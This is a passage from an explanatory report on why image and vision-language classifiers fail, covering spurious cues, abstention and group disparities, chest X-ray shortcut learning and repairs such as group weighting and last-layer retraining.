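$$E = q\,e_{\text{weak}} + (1-q)\,e_{\text{other}}$$

where the two e's are the error rates inside and outside the group.

| Weak group | Error rate in the group | Overall now | If the group doubles | If the group reaches half of all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures without the cue | 75% | 5% | 9.5% | 37.8% |
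| Dark and blurred pictures | 40% | 5% | 8.9% | 20.6% |
| Ten unknown species | 100% | 5% | 9.5% | 50.3% |

The cause makes almost no difference when each weak group's share doubles. The 37.8% is so high because it is based on pictures without grass going from 6% to 50%, more than an eightfold rise. A change that large is quite possible for a background, since one reserve may be nearly all grassland and the next mostly woodland. Ten rare species are much less likely to make up half the animals at a new site, though they could on another continent. The team therefore needs to estimate how far the weak group's share could change at the sites where it plans to use the classifier.

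The formula also assumes that the two error rates stay the same at the new site. They may change if, for example, the pictures without grass show bare soil at the old site but rivers at the new one, and the classifier associates rivers with some other animal.

If the teams can pass doubtful cases to a biologist, the error rate on the remaining pictures depends on how well the classifier's confidence predicts its errors. If the second classifier's 1,000 least confident answers are exactly the dark and blurred pictures, reviewing them removes 400 errors and leaves 100 in 9,000, or 1.1%. If confidence were unrelated to errors, 1,000 reviewed pictures would contain about 50 of the 500 errors, and the error rate on the rest would still be 5%.

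Suppose a review costs 1 unit and an error costs 20.

| Policy | Reviews | Remaining errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Review 1,000, confidence gives good warning | 1,000 | 100 | 3,000 |
| Review 1,000, confidence gives no warning | 1,000 | 450 | 10,000 |
| Good warning, but the biologists misidentify 200 of the 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 7,000 |

The last row matters especially for difficult images. If the photo doesn't show the horns, a biologist may do no better than the classifier, so review may only replace the classifier's error with the biologist's.

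If a wet season doubled the number of dark and blurred pictures, a fixed confidence threshold would send the biologists about 2,000 pictures instead of 1,000. If they had time for only 1,000, about 489 errors would remain in the 9,000 unreviewed pictures, or 5.4%. The improvement to 1.1% therefore depends on the classifier being less confident on difficult pictures, the biologists being able to read those pictures, and there being enough biologists to review them.

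Giving every error the same weight of 20 units is probably the least realistic assumption. If the survey is meant to find hirolas, missing one could easily matter more than labelling fifty cows as buffalo. In that case, a classifier whose few errors are all on hirolas would do the most harm of the three.

### How abstention can widen the gap between groups

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested whether models are less confident on the pictures they get wrong. They trained ordinary models on five datasets with known spurious correlations and let the models abstain when their confidence fell below a threshold. Three of the datasets contain images: Waterbirds, the CelebA photographs of celebrities, and chest X-rays in which the model looks for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung).

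As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but accuracy in the worst group did not always rise. On CelebA it fell steadily, so the more confident the model was about a picture in that group, the more likely it was to be wrong. On Waterbirds and the X-rays it sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. On a text dataset it rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half the cases, but accuracy in the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, widening the gap between them from 12 points to 20.

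In the X-ray data, the cue is a chest tube or other device. Doctors commonly treat an effusion with a tube, so a model can use the tube to predict the effusion. The worst group is patients who have an effusion but no device. Jones and colleagues point out that the model matters most for these patients, since doctors may not have diagnosed or treated them yet.

To explain the results, they give every answer a margin M. This is the model's confidence if the answer is right, and minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. With a threshold τ, the model answers only when M is at least τ or at most −τ, and its accuracy on the pictures it answers is

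$$A(\tau) = \frac{P(M \ge \tau)}{P(M \ge \tau) + P(M \le -\tau)}$$

Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In the larger group the average margin is 1, and in the worst group it is −0.25.

| | Accuracy with no abstention | Accuracy with τ = 1 | Share answered with τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| Worst group | 40% | 32% | 33% |

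Abstention removes the answers with margins near zero, and in the worst group, more of the remaining answers are wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions that includes the bell curve, abstaining more raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below 50%. The margins they measured weren't all symmetric, and the theorem doesn't cover the mixed results on Waterbirds and the X-rays.

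Abstention can raise a group's accuracy and still leave it further behind other groups. For each threshold, the researchers used the remaining right and wrong answers to calculate what each group's accuracy would be if abstention had ignored group membership. The real models' worst-group accuracy was substantially lower than this. The researchers also trained models to minimise the worst group's loss, as Sagawa and colleagues had done with Waterbirds, and abstention consistently raised these models' worst-group accuracy. Confidence seems to be a fair guide to when to abstain only if the groups already have similar accuracy without abstention.

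### Abstention in vision-language models

Those models had all trained on the biased data, so a vision-language model used without further training might behave differently. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three such models on the Waterbirds pictures: OpenAI's CLIP, a CLIP trained on LAION-2B, and SigLIP. They used two sets of labels. One listed 200 bird species, which they pooled into waterbirds and landbirds, and the other had only "waterbird" and "landbird". They measured confidence as the gap between the two classes' scores.

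| Model | Labels | Worst-group error, answering about 90% | About 80% | About 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 200 species | 30.6% | 28.1% | 24.0% |
| LAION CLIP | 200 species | 30.0% | 25.7% | 21.4% |
| SigLIP | 200 species | 6.7% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| OpenAI CLIP | Two classes | 57.2% | 58.9% | 60.8% |
| LAION CLIP | Two classes | 73.0% | 76.7% | 78.6% |
| SigLIP | Two classes | 51.2% | 52.3% | 52.7% |

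Overall error fell in all six cases as the models answered for fewer pictures. Worst-group error fell with species names and rose with the two general names. This is what we would expect from Jones and colleagues' theorem, because worst-group error starts below 50% in the top three rows and above 50% in the bottom three. SigLIP's rise of 1.5 points is small enough to be chance, but the agreement in the other five cases is hard to dismiss. With the same model and pictures, changing the label texts can therefore determine whether abstention helps or harms the worst group.

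Error rates don't show how often each group gets an answer at all. With species names and a threshold meant to answer 80% of pictures, OpenAI's CLIP answered 80.3% overall but only 67.0% in the least-answered group. For LAION CLIP, the figures were 81.9% and 59.9%. Whether this gap is harmful depends on what happens to the unanswered pictures. If a biologist reviews them promptly, the group with the most errors also gets the most attention, but if they sit in a queue for a month, results for that group are delayed the most.

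Sahoo and colleagues also changed the backgrounds to test whether they were responsible, keeping the bird, its position and its size the same across 23,176 composites. Moving a bird between land and water shifted the margin more than moving it to another background of the same type, by a factor of 1.67 for OpenAI's CLIP, 1.56 for LAION CLIP and 1.39 for SigLIP. So the type of background affects confidence, but any change of background affects it quite a lot. Pasting birds onto new backgrounds may also exaggerate or hide some of the effect.

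They then tried a different measure of confidence, the top class's score on its own. On Waterbirds with species names, this cut the gap between overall coverage and coverage of the least-answered group from between 13 and 22 points to between 4 and 6, but raised the overall error rate by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On NICO++, which has 60 kinds of object in six settings, it raised the error in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points.

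Even coverage alone doesn't show that a confidence measure is good, because abstaining at random would achieve it perfectly. The researchers therefore compared the new measure with a version of the old one that had random noise mixed in. On Waterbirds, the new measure did better than the noisy version. On NICO++ with OpenAI's CLIP, the old measure with some amount of noise matched the new one on either evenness of coverage or number of errors, and beat it on the other. A team therefore has to compare confidence measures on its own groups rather than rely on someone else's benchmark.

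### When confidence gives little warning

Multimodal language models are a harder case, because their answers are free text. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues tested whether the probability a model gives its own answer predicts that the answer is right, using factual questions for which the model had passed the recognition check in their attribution tree. They ranked the answers by confidence and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if the right answers come first. Ranking by confidence scored 30.0 out of 100, while a random order would score about 29.6, the percentage of answers that were right.

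A threshold on that number would be nearly useless, because a biologist who reviewed the least confident tenth of the answers would find hardly more errors than in a random tenth. The best of several more elaborate uncertainty measures averaged no more than 31.4.

The information does seem to exist inside the models. A simple classifier trained on their internal features from before they produced any of the answer scored 62.7. So the result shows that the usual confidence score fails, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of warning. It also comes from only four open models. The score may fail partly because a correct free-text answer can have a low probability when there are many ways to word it. A model that picks from a short list of labels might do better.

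For recognition itself, ordering by confidence was a little more useful, scoring 77.2 against 74.5 for a random order, but that difference is still a weak basis for a review policy.

Models can be overconfident on difficult images, although these should be the favourable case because a blurred picture should lower confidence. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) found that a confidence threshold worked on ordinary material, but that confidence fell too little when the researchers degraded the evidence. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues cite two similar results. In one, vision-language models rarely flagged artificially damaged medical images as poor, even when asked to, and went on to give a diagnosis. In the other, models gave overconfident wrong answers about degraded charts.

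This makes the 1.1% in the invented example less reliable. The calculation holds only if the classifier is less confident on the dark pictures, and a test on last year's pictures can confirm that only for the kinds of darkness and blur they contain. If a lens later gets scratched, the classifier may stay just as confident. A team can check this in advance by damaging some labelled pictures and counting how many wrong answers stay above the threshold.

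### Chest X-ray models that learned the hospital

The best-documented cases of spurious cues with practical consequences come from chest X-rays. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia detector that Geirhos and colleagues used as an example, which learned to identify the hospital. The detector was a research model in a simulated screening task, and no doctor used it on patients. The researchers further trained an ImageNet-pretrained model on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana for testing.

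The network's AUC is the chance that it gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two training hospitals combined and 0.815 on those from Indiana.

The other results suggest that the 0.931 was too high to begin with, not that the network got worse in Indiana. The network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within the NIH alone, no better than in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking patients by hospital without looking at the images would have scored 0.861 on the combined set. A hospital that bought the network because of the 0.931 would have seen worse performance than it expected, even with patients just like those in the study.

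A further experiment showed that the cue can do harm as well as inflate the score. Zech and colleagues drew five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each of two hospitals. They kept pneumonia at 5% of every set but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
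| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The balanced set gave a lower score than all four unbalanced sets at the training hospitals and a higher score than all four in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, and the 95% intervals for the highest and lowest scores overlap. Still, a team that picked its model by the score at the training hospitals would have picked the one that scored worst in Indiana.

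Using a model only where it was trained doesn't remove the problem. Another of their networks identified which Mount Sinai department had taken an X-ray, without error on 6,254 images. The emergency department used machines from a different manufacturer, and its images were stored with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model could use the department as a cue even within a single hospital.

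#### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt similar networks, also pretrained on ImageNet. The positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites and the negative ones from the NIH, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the disease perfectly. On X-rays from a region of Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance.

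They then tested a suspected cue directly. X-rays usually carry a small marker showing left or right, and its style differed between the sources. Putting a marker typical of the COVID X-rays onto a negative X-ray raised the predicted odds of COVID, and the reverse swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing a network at a new hospital can fail to reveal its reliance on a cue that works there too. Their networks could predict a patient's sex from X-rays from both sources. If more of the COVID patients were men at both, a network could use sex to predict COVID without losing accuracy at the new hospital. Zech and colleagues make the same point about collapsed lungs, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network that relies on the tube may score well at every hospital and still miss a collapsed lung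 in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and doesn't have a tube yet.

None of this shows that patients were harmed. The team worked at the University of Washington's Allen School, which said in 2021 that at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but that it was unclear whether anyone used it for more than research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnose COVID with a laboratory test. It is more certain that work was wasted. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review, a year into the pandemic, that found a lack of clinically viable models, and gives shortcut learning as a major reason.

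#### Later X-ray studies

Cropping images to the lungs removes the markers, but *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* found that networks still learned cues specific to the source when it tested this on COVID-19 and pneumonia. The researchers suggest that sicker patients may have been lying down, or that a COVID ward may have had its own machine with recognisable image characteristics.

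The opposite test gives a similar result. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) covered the clinically relevant parts of X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. Every network they trained on it still did better than chance. Like the trough with no animal beside it, this test doesn't show how much a network uses the surroundings when the lungs are also visible.

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined MedCLIP, a vision-language model for chest X-rays. They kept its image encoder fixed and trained a simple classifier on its features to detect collapsed lungs. The comparison below uses results they cite from an earlier network trained on the same NIH collection.

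| Model | AUC, X-rays with a chest drain | AUC, without | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier network (DenseNet-121) | 0.940 | 0.770 | 0.170 |
| MedCLIP with a trained classifier | 0.840 | 0.812 | 0.028 |

The smaller gap is encouraging, and MedCLIP's score is higher for the patients without a drain, who need the diagnosis most. But Pedersen and colleagues found faults in the data that could hide part of a gap. For X-rays without a collapsed lung, a program had assigned the drain labels. Of five X-rays they inspected by eye, three were labelled "no drain" but showed one. Five is far too few to estimate the rate of such mistakes, but mixing up the two groups tends to shrink the measured gap between them. PadChest also includes an X-ray of a skull labelled with lung diseases.

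Their MedCLIP classifier was overconfident whether or not there was a drain. Earlier researchers who used MedCLIP with label texts had found the opposite fault, with probabilities bunched around 50%. How a team attaches labels to the same image encoder can therefore change what a confidence of 90% means, so a threshold chosen for one version shouldn't be reused for another.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

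A hospital can send a doubtful X-ray to a radiologist, but a moving car may have only a few seconds to respond. In March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car used a much larger system than a pretrained vision classifier, combining cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

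The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system's design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. The sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact. The system then labelled her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unidentified object at different times. Each time the label changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to predict her path.

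Of the three causes, missing knowledge fits this crash best, though the gap was in the system's design as well as in what a model had learned. Poor visibility is unlikely to have been the main problem, even at night, because radar and lidar don't need daylight and the system made an early detection. The investigators named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, so the classification failure was one of several things that went wrong.

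The case also bears on two of the four questions. The person harmed by the error was outside the car and had no part in the test. The changing label was a kind of warning, because it indicated doubt, but the system didn't slow the car in response. When a car's classifier abstains, the car has to take some safe action by itself, because the person who is supposed to take over may not be watching.

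### Errors that someone provokes on purpose

So far, the weak group's share of the pictures, q, has depended on which pictures happened to come in. Someone who wants the classifier to fail can send only pictures from the weak group, which sets q to 1. In the invented example, the error rate is then 75% for the classifier that relies on grass, 40% for the one that has trouble with dark pictures and 100% for the one with ten unknown species, although all three have a 5% error rate on the team's own test.

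Cues are probably the easiest of the three to exploit. A cue is often simple to add or remove without changing the object, and the same one may work on many pictures. An attacker doesn't need access to the model, only a good guess about what it relies on. In an experiment, DeGrave and colleagues swapped a small marker with no medical meaning and moved the prediction in the direction they chose.

Misleading text is the most familiar form. A model that learned from captioned pictures may rely heavily on any words it can read, so a sign or label with the wrong name can pull its answer towards that name. Someone might use this to get a prohibited item past a shopping site's filter, or to make a harmless picture look like a prohibited one. A person would hardly be fooled, because the object stays in plain view.

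The logo on the truck pictures and the names printed on the altered ones both lowered accuracy, but nobody had chosen those words to produce a particular wrong answer. Text chosen for that purpose could well cause more errors. A network that can't read isn't vulnerable in the same way, though it may still respond to the appearance of a logo or watermark.

Obscuring the camera's view is easy too, but it's more likely to be noticed. If the classifier's confidence falls, the picture goes to a person, and someone will inspect a camera that sends only black frames. The remaining risk is that someone who can produce thousands of unreadable pictures could fill the review queue and delay everything else in it.

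Exploiting missing knowledge takes more effort, because the person must find something that the classifier has never learned and that serves their purpose. The effort can be worthwhile when the label list is public. For example, a smuggler who knows which fifty species a customs classifier covers has good reason to trade in one it doesn't cover, since the classifier may confidently give even a clear, well-lit photograph of that species a harmless label.

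A cue that causes few accidental errors can therefore still do serious harm where someone gains from a wrong answer. People planning a wildlife survey should use the 5% average and the likely change in backgrounds, while those running a customs office or a content filter should plan for the 75%.

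## Choosing a repair that fits the cause

A team that can't accept such an error rate has to change the classifier, the pictures or how people use its answers. Most changes help with only one cause. For example, a sharper camera won't stop a network from relying on grass, and training on more varied backgrounds won't make a black frame readable.

### Giving more weight to the groups where a cue fails

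Ordinary training minimises the average loss, in which a small group counts for little. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimised the loss of whichever group was doing worst:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_g}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big]$$

Here D_g contains the training pictures in group g, such as waterbirds on land. A model that uses only the background gives a waterbird on land a probability of 56/3,554, or 1.6%, of being a waterbird. Its loss on those pictures is 4.15, but there are only 56 of them, so they contribute 0.05 to the average loss of 0.17. The worst-group objective equals 4.15, and only better predictions on waterbirds on land can lower it.

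Each group has a weight. At every step, the training program multiplies the group's weight by e^{ηℓ}, where ℓ is the group's current loss and η sets how fast the weights change. It then rescales the weights to add up to one. A group with a high loss therefore counts more and more in training until the network improves on it.

This method greatly raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after a single pass, but it can fail if a large network memorises the training set. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so weighting the groups differently has little effect. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined the method with strong regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training images.

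Someone also has to label the cue in the training pictures. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports minority-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 60% with ordinary training and 83% with group weighting and complete labels. When only some pictures had group labels, group weighting scored about 44%, judging by the differences the paper gives, so partial labelling can be worse than none.

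### Retraining only the last layer

A repair that takes less computation keeps the network's features and refits only the weights that turn them into class scores. For a ResNet-50 with two classes, this means fitting about 4,100 parameters instead of more than 20 million. The refitting uses equal numbers of pictures from each group, so the background no longer helps to predict the label. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used this method, called Deep Feature Reweighting, on their satellite images.

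Retraining the final layer can work only if the features already distinguish the objects. If the feature vector doesn't reflect the shape of a hirola's horns, no choice of final weights can make the classifier use that shape. A comparison with reference pictures can give an early indication of whether the features capture such differences.

Balancing the groups also gives little protection against changes within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested several repairs after changing what the minority groups contained. Last-layer retraining did substantially worse on a dataset of coloured digits, and most methods lost accuracy on Waterbirds when the mix of species changed. A team that balances its pictures of troughs should therefore include several kinds of trough.

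### Generating pictures that break the correlation

If a team has too few hirolas without troughs, it can generate some. Chegini and Feizi (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation*, asked ChatGPT for unusual backgrounds for each ImageNet class. CLIP then chose the background that best matched each of a classifier's failures. An image generator made pictures of the class in the most common of these settings, such as a tench (a fish) in someone's hand. Finally, they retrained the last layer on real and generated pictures together, minimising

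$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{original}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{generated}}$$

with λ set to 0.5. They used half of the failures to choose the backgrounds and kept the other half for testing.

Pictures that target the fault correct more of the failures than extra pictures in general. For a ResNet-50, pictures with matching backgrounds corrected 27.2% of the held-out failures, while control pictures generated from the class name alone corrected 10.7%. Across the networks listed, the difference was between about 6 and 19 percentage points. That range excludes four DINO networks because their control scores are identical to those of four ResNets, apparently by mistake.

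But the repair also made many correct answers wrong. The ResNet-50 had misclassified 23.7% of a separate set of 20,000 test pictures. Correcting 27.2% of those errors without adding new ones would have raised accuracy by 6.4 points. Accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, from 76.3% to 76.7%, and with the control pictures it reached 76.6%. Chegini and Feizi conclude that wrong associations with backgrounds cause more than 21% of the models' errors. The result doesn't support that, because many of the corrected answers may have been close decisions that any retraining could change.

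### A small balanced dataset against a large biased one

A small set of carefully chosen pictures can be enough for a repair. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used CelebA, in which women are far more likely than men to be blond. They edited 32 photographs, changing blond hair to another colour or the reverse and keeping the face, age and hairstyle the same. The originals and edits together made 64 pictures in which only hair colour predicted the label.

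A CLIP model fine-tuned on these 64 pictures was accurate and had much higher effective robustness than the same model fine-tuned on all of the more than 160,000 training photographs in CelebA. The 64 pictures showed only women, so the model had to generalize to men from fine-tuning data that included none. Networks trained from scratch on edited pairs also became more robust, but they needed many more pictures to reach similar accuracy. Pretraining evidently supplied the variety that the small dataset lacked.

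Editing worked better than choosing equal numbers of photographs from each group, perhaps because equal groups can still differ in age or hairstyle. For the hirola, the equivalent pair would show the same trough at the same hour, once with a hirola and once with a cow. Replacing an animal convincingly is harder than recolouring hair, so a team may do better with real photographs from the same camera. The experiment covers only one simple attribute, so 64 pictures may not be enough to separate twenty species.

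### When suppressing one cue strengthens another

Balancing the troughs could also lead the classifier to rely on a fence instead. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, 2023) built the UrbanCars dataset to test this. The classifier must tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training pictures, 95% of the cars have a matching background and, independently, 95% have a matching object beside them, such as a fire hydrant for a city car or a cow for a country car.

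The table shows accuracy on test images. The first column of figures uses the same mix of groups as the training set. The other figures are that accuracy minus the losses Li and colleagues report.

| Training method | Usual mix | Only the background is unusual | Only the object is unusual | Both are unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group weighting, both cues labelled | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
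| Group weighting, only backgrounds labelled | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group weighting, only objects labelled | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Last layer retrained, both cues labelled | 89.7% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

When the researchers labelled only the backgrounds, accuracy on cars with an unusual background rose by about ten points, but accuracy on cars with an unusual object fell by 17. It fell because, in every training group defined by car type and background, 95% of the cars still have the matching object. A network that classified cars by the object alone would therefore be right 95% of the time in all four groups, and group weighting would do little to make it learn the shape of the car.

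Even so, the one-cue repairs raised accuracy on the hardest pictures from 28% to about 40%. Whether such a repair is worthwhile depends on how often each combination occurs in the images the team will classify.

Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, swaps backgrounds and objects between classes and trains a separate last layer on each kind of altered picture. Another small classifier estimates which kind of change a new picture resembles and weights the last layers accordingly. The method did best by far, but it requires the team to know every important cue and be able to edit it.

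#### The watermark test

The researchers also found a cue in ImageNet itself. Many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of the validation ones do. Adding a similar watermark to every validation picture lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Some of that drop probably came from the watermark hiding part of the object, since the average probability of "carton" rose by only 7.6 points.

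They then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on pictures altered to weaken one cue at a time.

| Pictures used for retraining | Accuracy lost with a watermark | Gain for real cartons with a watermark | Accuracy lost with a mismatched background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 25.4 | 30 | 5.2 |
| Random watermarks | 5.8 | 14 | 5.3 |
| Changed textures | 25.9 | 36 | 5.7 |
| Changed backgrounds | 25.0 | 36 | 4.7 |
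| All three, Last Layer Ensemble | 6.2 | 10 | 3.8 |

All figures are in percentage points, and lower values mean less reliance on the cue. Each repair reduced reliance on the cue it targeted, but the evidence that it increased reliance on the other cues is weak. The validation set has only 50 cartons, so the rise from 30 to 36 points comes from three pictures, and the changes in the last column are mostly below half a point. The car results are much stronger evidence.

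Watermarks also affected larger pretrained models, raising CLIP's accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a collection used to train some CLIP models.

### Whether a model can learn to ignore cues in general

Since a team will rarely know every cue, it would help if training on some cues taught a model to ignore others. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* tested this by fine-tuning two multimodal language models on about 70% of its 124 spurious correlations, using 10% to monitor training and the remaining 20% to test the models. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

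| Fine-tuned on | Original pictures, new cues | Synthetic pictures, new cues | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.2% | 41.9% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 38.2% | 79.8% |
| Original pictures with cues | 45.6% | 45.1% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic pictures with cues | 78.4% | 75.6% | 67.2% |
| Synthetic pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 64.6% | 74.5% |

Training on ordinary questions didn't help, so extra training alone can't explain the gain. The model also improved on original photographs, which shows that it hadn't merely adapted to the image generator's style. Llama 3.2 11B improved similarly, from 41.6% to 80.0% on the original photographs, but its score on ordinary questions fell from 73.4% to 56.8%.

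That loss casts doubt on whether the models learned to ignore cues. In the fine-tuning pictures, the most obvious answer was usually wrong, so a model could score well by learning to avoid it. This new shortcut would cause errors on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Testing the fine-tuned models on the matching pictures without the cue would help settle this, because a model that ignored the cue would do equally well on both versions.

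For Qwen, the repair raised accuracy by 43.2 points on misleading pictures and lowered it by 14.0 on ordinary ones, so it would improve overall accuracy only if more than about a quarter of the questions contained a misleading cue (14.0 / 57.2). Warning the model about spurious features had a smaller effect, raising its score on all the original pictures from 37.9% to 51.6%, but it also slightly raised the score on ordinary questions. A team that meets misleading cues only occasionally should try the warning first.

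### Getting better evidence for difficult images

If a picture lacks the necessary detail, the most direct repair is to take a better one, with more light, a faster shutter or a camera closer to the animals. The team should also check how much detail its software discards. In the earlier example, shrinking the photograph reduced a 200-pixel-wide animal to 11 pixels. Doubling the classifier's input width would give 22 pixels, while cropping the photograph to a 400-pixel-wide region around the animal before resizing would give 112.

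Taesiri and colleagues' experiments also support using the detail the camera recorded. Enlarging the pictures in ImageNet-A raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by about 14 percentage points, from almost zero, but adding detail with an image generator didn't help with the team's hardest pictures.

Several views can help if the classifier makes different mistakes on each. If it is right on 70% of single frames and its errors are independent, a majority of frames will be right 78% of the time with three frames and 84% with five. But frames from one burst usually share lighting. If darkness makes every frame wrong on 20% of visits, adding frames cannot raise accuracy above 80%. A trough that appears in every frame can limit accuracy in the same way, so a second camera at another angle may help more than a longer burst.

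Referral is worthwhile when the biologist makes enough fewer errors than the classifier to pay for the review:

$$(e_{\text{classifier}} - e_{\text{biologist}}) \times \text{cost of an error} > \text{cost of a review}$$

With the earlier costs of 20 units for an error and 1 for a review, the biologist's error rate has to be more than 5 percentage points lower than the classifier's. If the classifier is wrong on 40% of dark pictures, a biologist who is wrong on 20% of them meets that standard, but one who is wrong on 38% does not. In the second case, the team should record the animal as unidentified.

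### Supplying missing knowledge

The easiest repair for missing recognition knowledge is a clearer label, such as "boxer, a type of pet" or "Hunter's antelope". If the right name isn't on the list, CLIP needs only a new text label, while a network with fixed outputs needs a new output and labelled pictures to train it. Adding a class can also make the model mislabel pictures of similar classes that it used to classify correctly, so after adding "hirola" the team should recheck its pictures of topi.

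If CLIP doesn't connect any available name with the animal, reference pictures can supply the connection without retraining. One simple method combines the picture's similarity to the label text t_c with its similarity to the closest reference picture r of that class:

$$\text{score}(c) = (1-\alpha)\cos(v,t_c) + \alpha \max_{r \in R_c}\cos(v,r)$$

Suppose the text similarities are 0.24 for "hirola" and 0.26 for "cow", and the closest reference pictures have similarities of 0.81 and 0.72. With α = 0.5, "hirola" scores 0.525 and "cow" scores 0.490, so the classifier chooses "hirola". The team should choose α on other labelled pictures, because CLIP's picture-to-picture similarities are usually much higher than its picture-to-text ones.

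If the features don't separate the species, the team needs more training pictures, preferably of the hirola and its closest lookalikes. Accuracy tends to rise with the logarithm of a concept's frequency, so each further gain takes many more pictures than the last.

Factual questions need a different repair. If the model has the fact but can't recall it when shown a picture, it can name the subject before answering. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues cite work by Venhoff and others in which this improved performance. If the model lacks the fact, a program can look up text about the subject and add it to the question. The lookup depends on correct recognition, since a model that mistakes a hirola for a topi would receive facts about the wrong animal.

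More information isn't always better. A distinctive clue helped Min and colleagues' models far more than a general description did. Printing the name on pictures such as an Adidas logo with four stripes made models less accurate.

### Letting the predicted cause choose the remedy

In an experiment published in July 2026, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues used their attribution tree to choose the remedy. Before each model answered, small classifiers used its internal features to predict one of the tree's outcomes. If they predicted success, the model's original answer was kept. Otherwise, GPT-5 provided help and the model answered again.

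| Predicted outcome | Help from GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Visual-evidence failure | A clearer version of the damaged picture |
| Unknown entity | The subject's name and a short description |
| Unrecallable fact | A new question containing the name the original model had given |
| Unknown fact | One to three relevant facts about the subject the original model had named |

Accuracy rose by 30.8 to 39.3 points.

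| Model | iNaturalist, before | After | PopVQA, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 10.1% | 46.6% | 31.0% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 4.8% | 39.6% | 31.5% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 6.3% | 45.6% | 30.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 12.1% | 45.5% | 21.9% | 55.1% |

These are large gains, but much of the knowledge came from GPT-5, a stronger model. In most settings, the unknown-fact remedy contributed the most. For that remedy, GPT-5 saw the question and wrote facts to help answer it, so the original model may often have needed only to copy the answer. The results from rewriting the question are better evidence for matching the remedy to the cause, because GPT-5 added no facts in that case.

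The researchers report no control that gave every question the same help or assigned the remedies at random, so we can't tell how much the predictions contributed. The predictions probably helped little in choosing between the two factual remedies, since even the best predictor was barely better than chance at telling those cases apart. Supplying facts should also work in many cases where rewriting the question would have been enough, so supplying them by mistake loses little accuracy.

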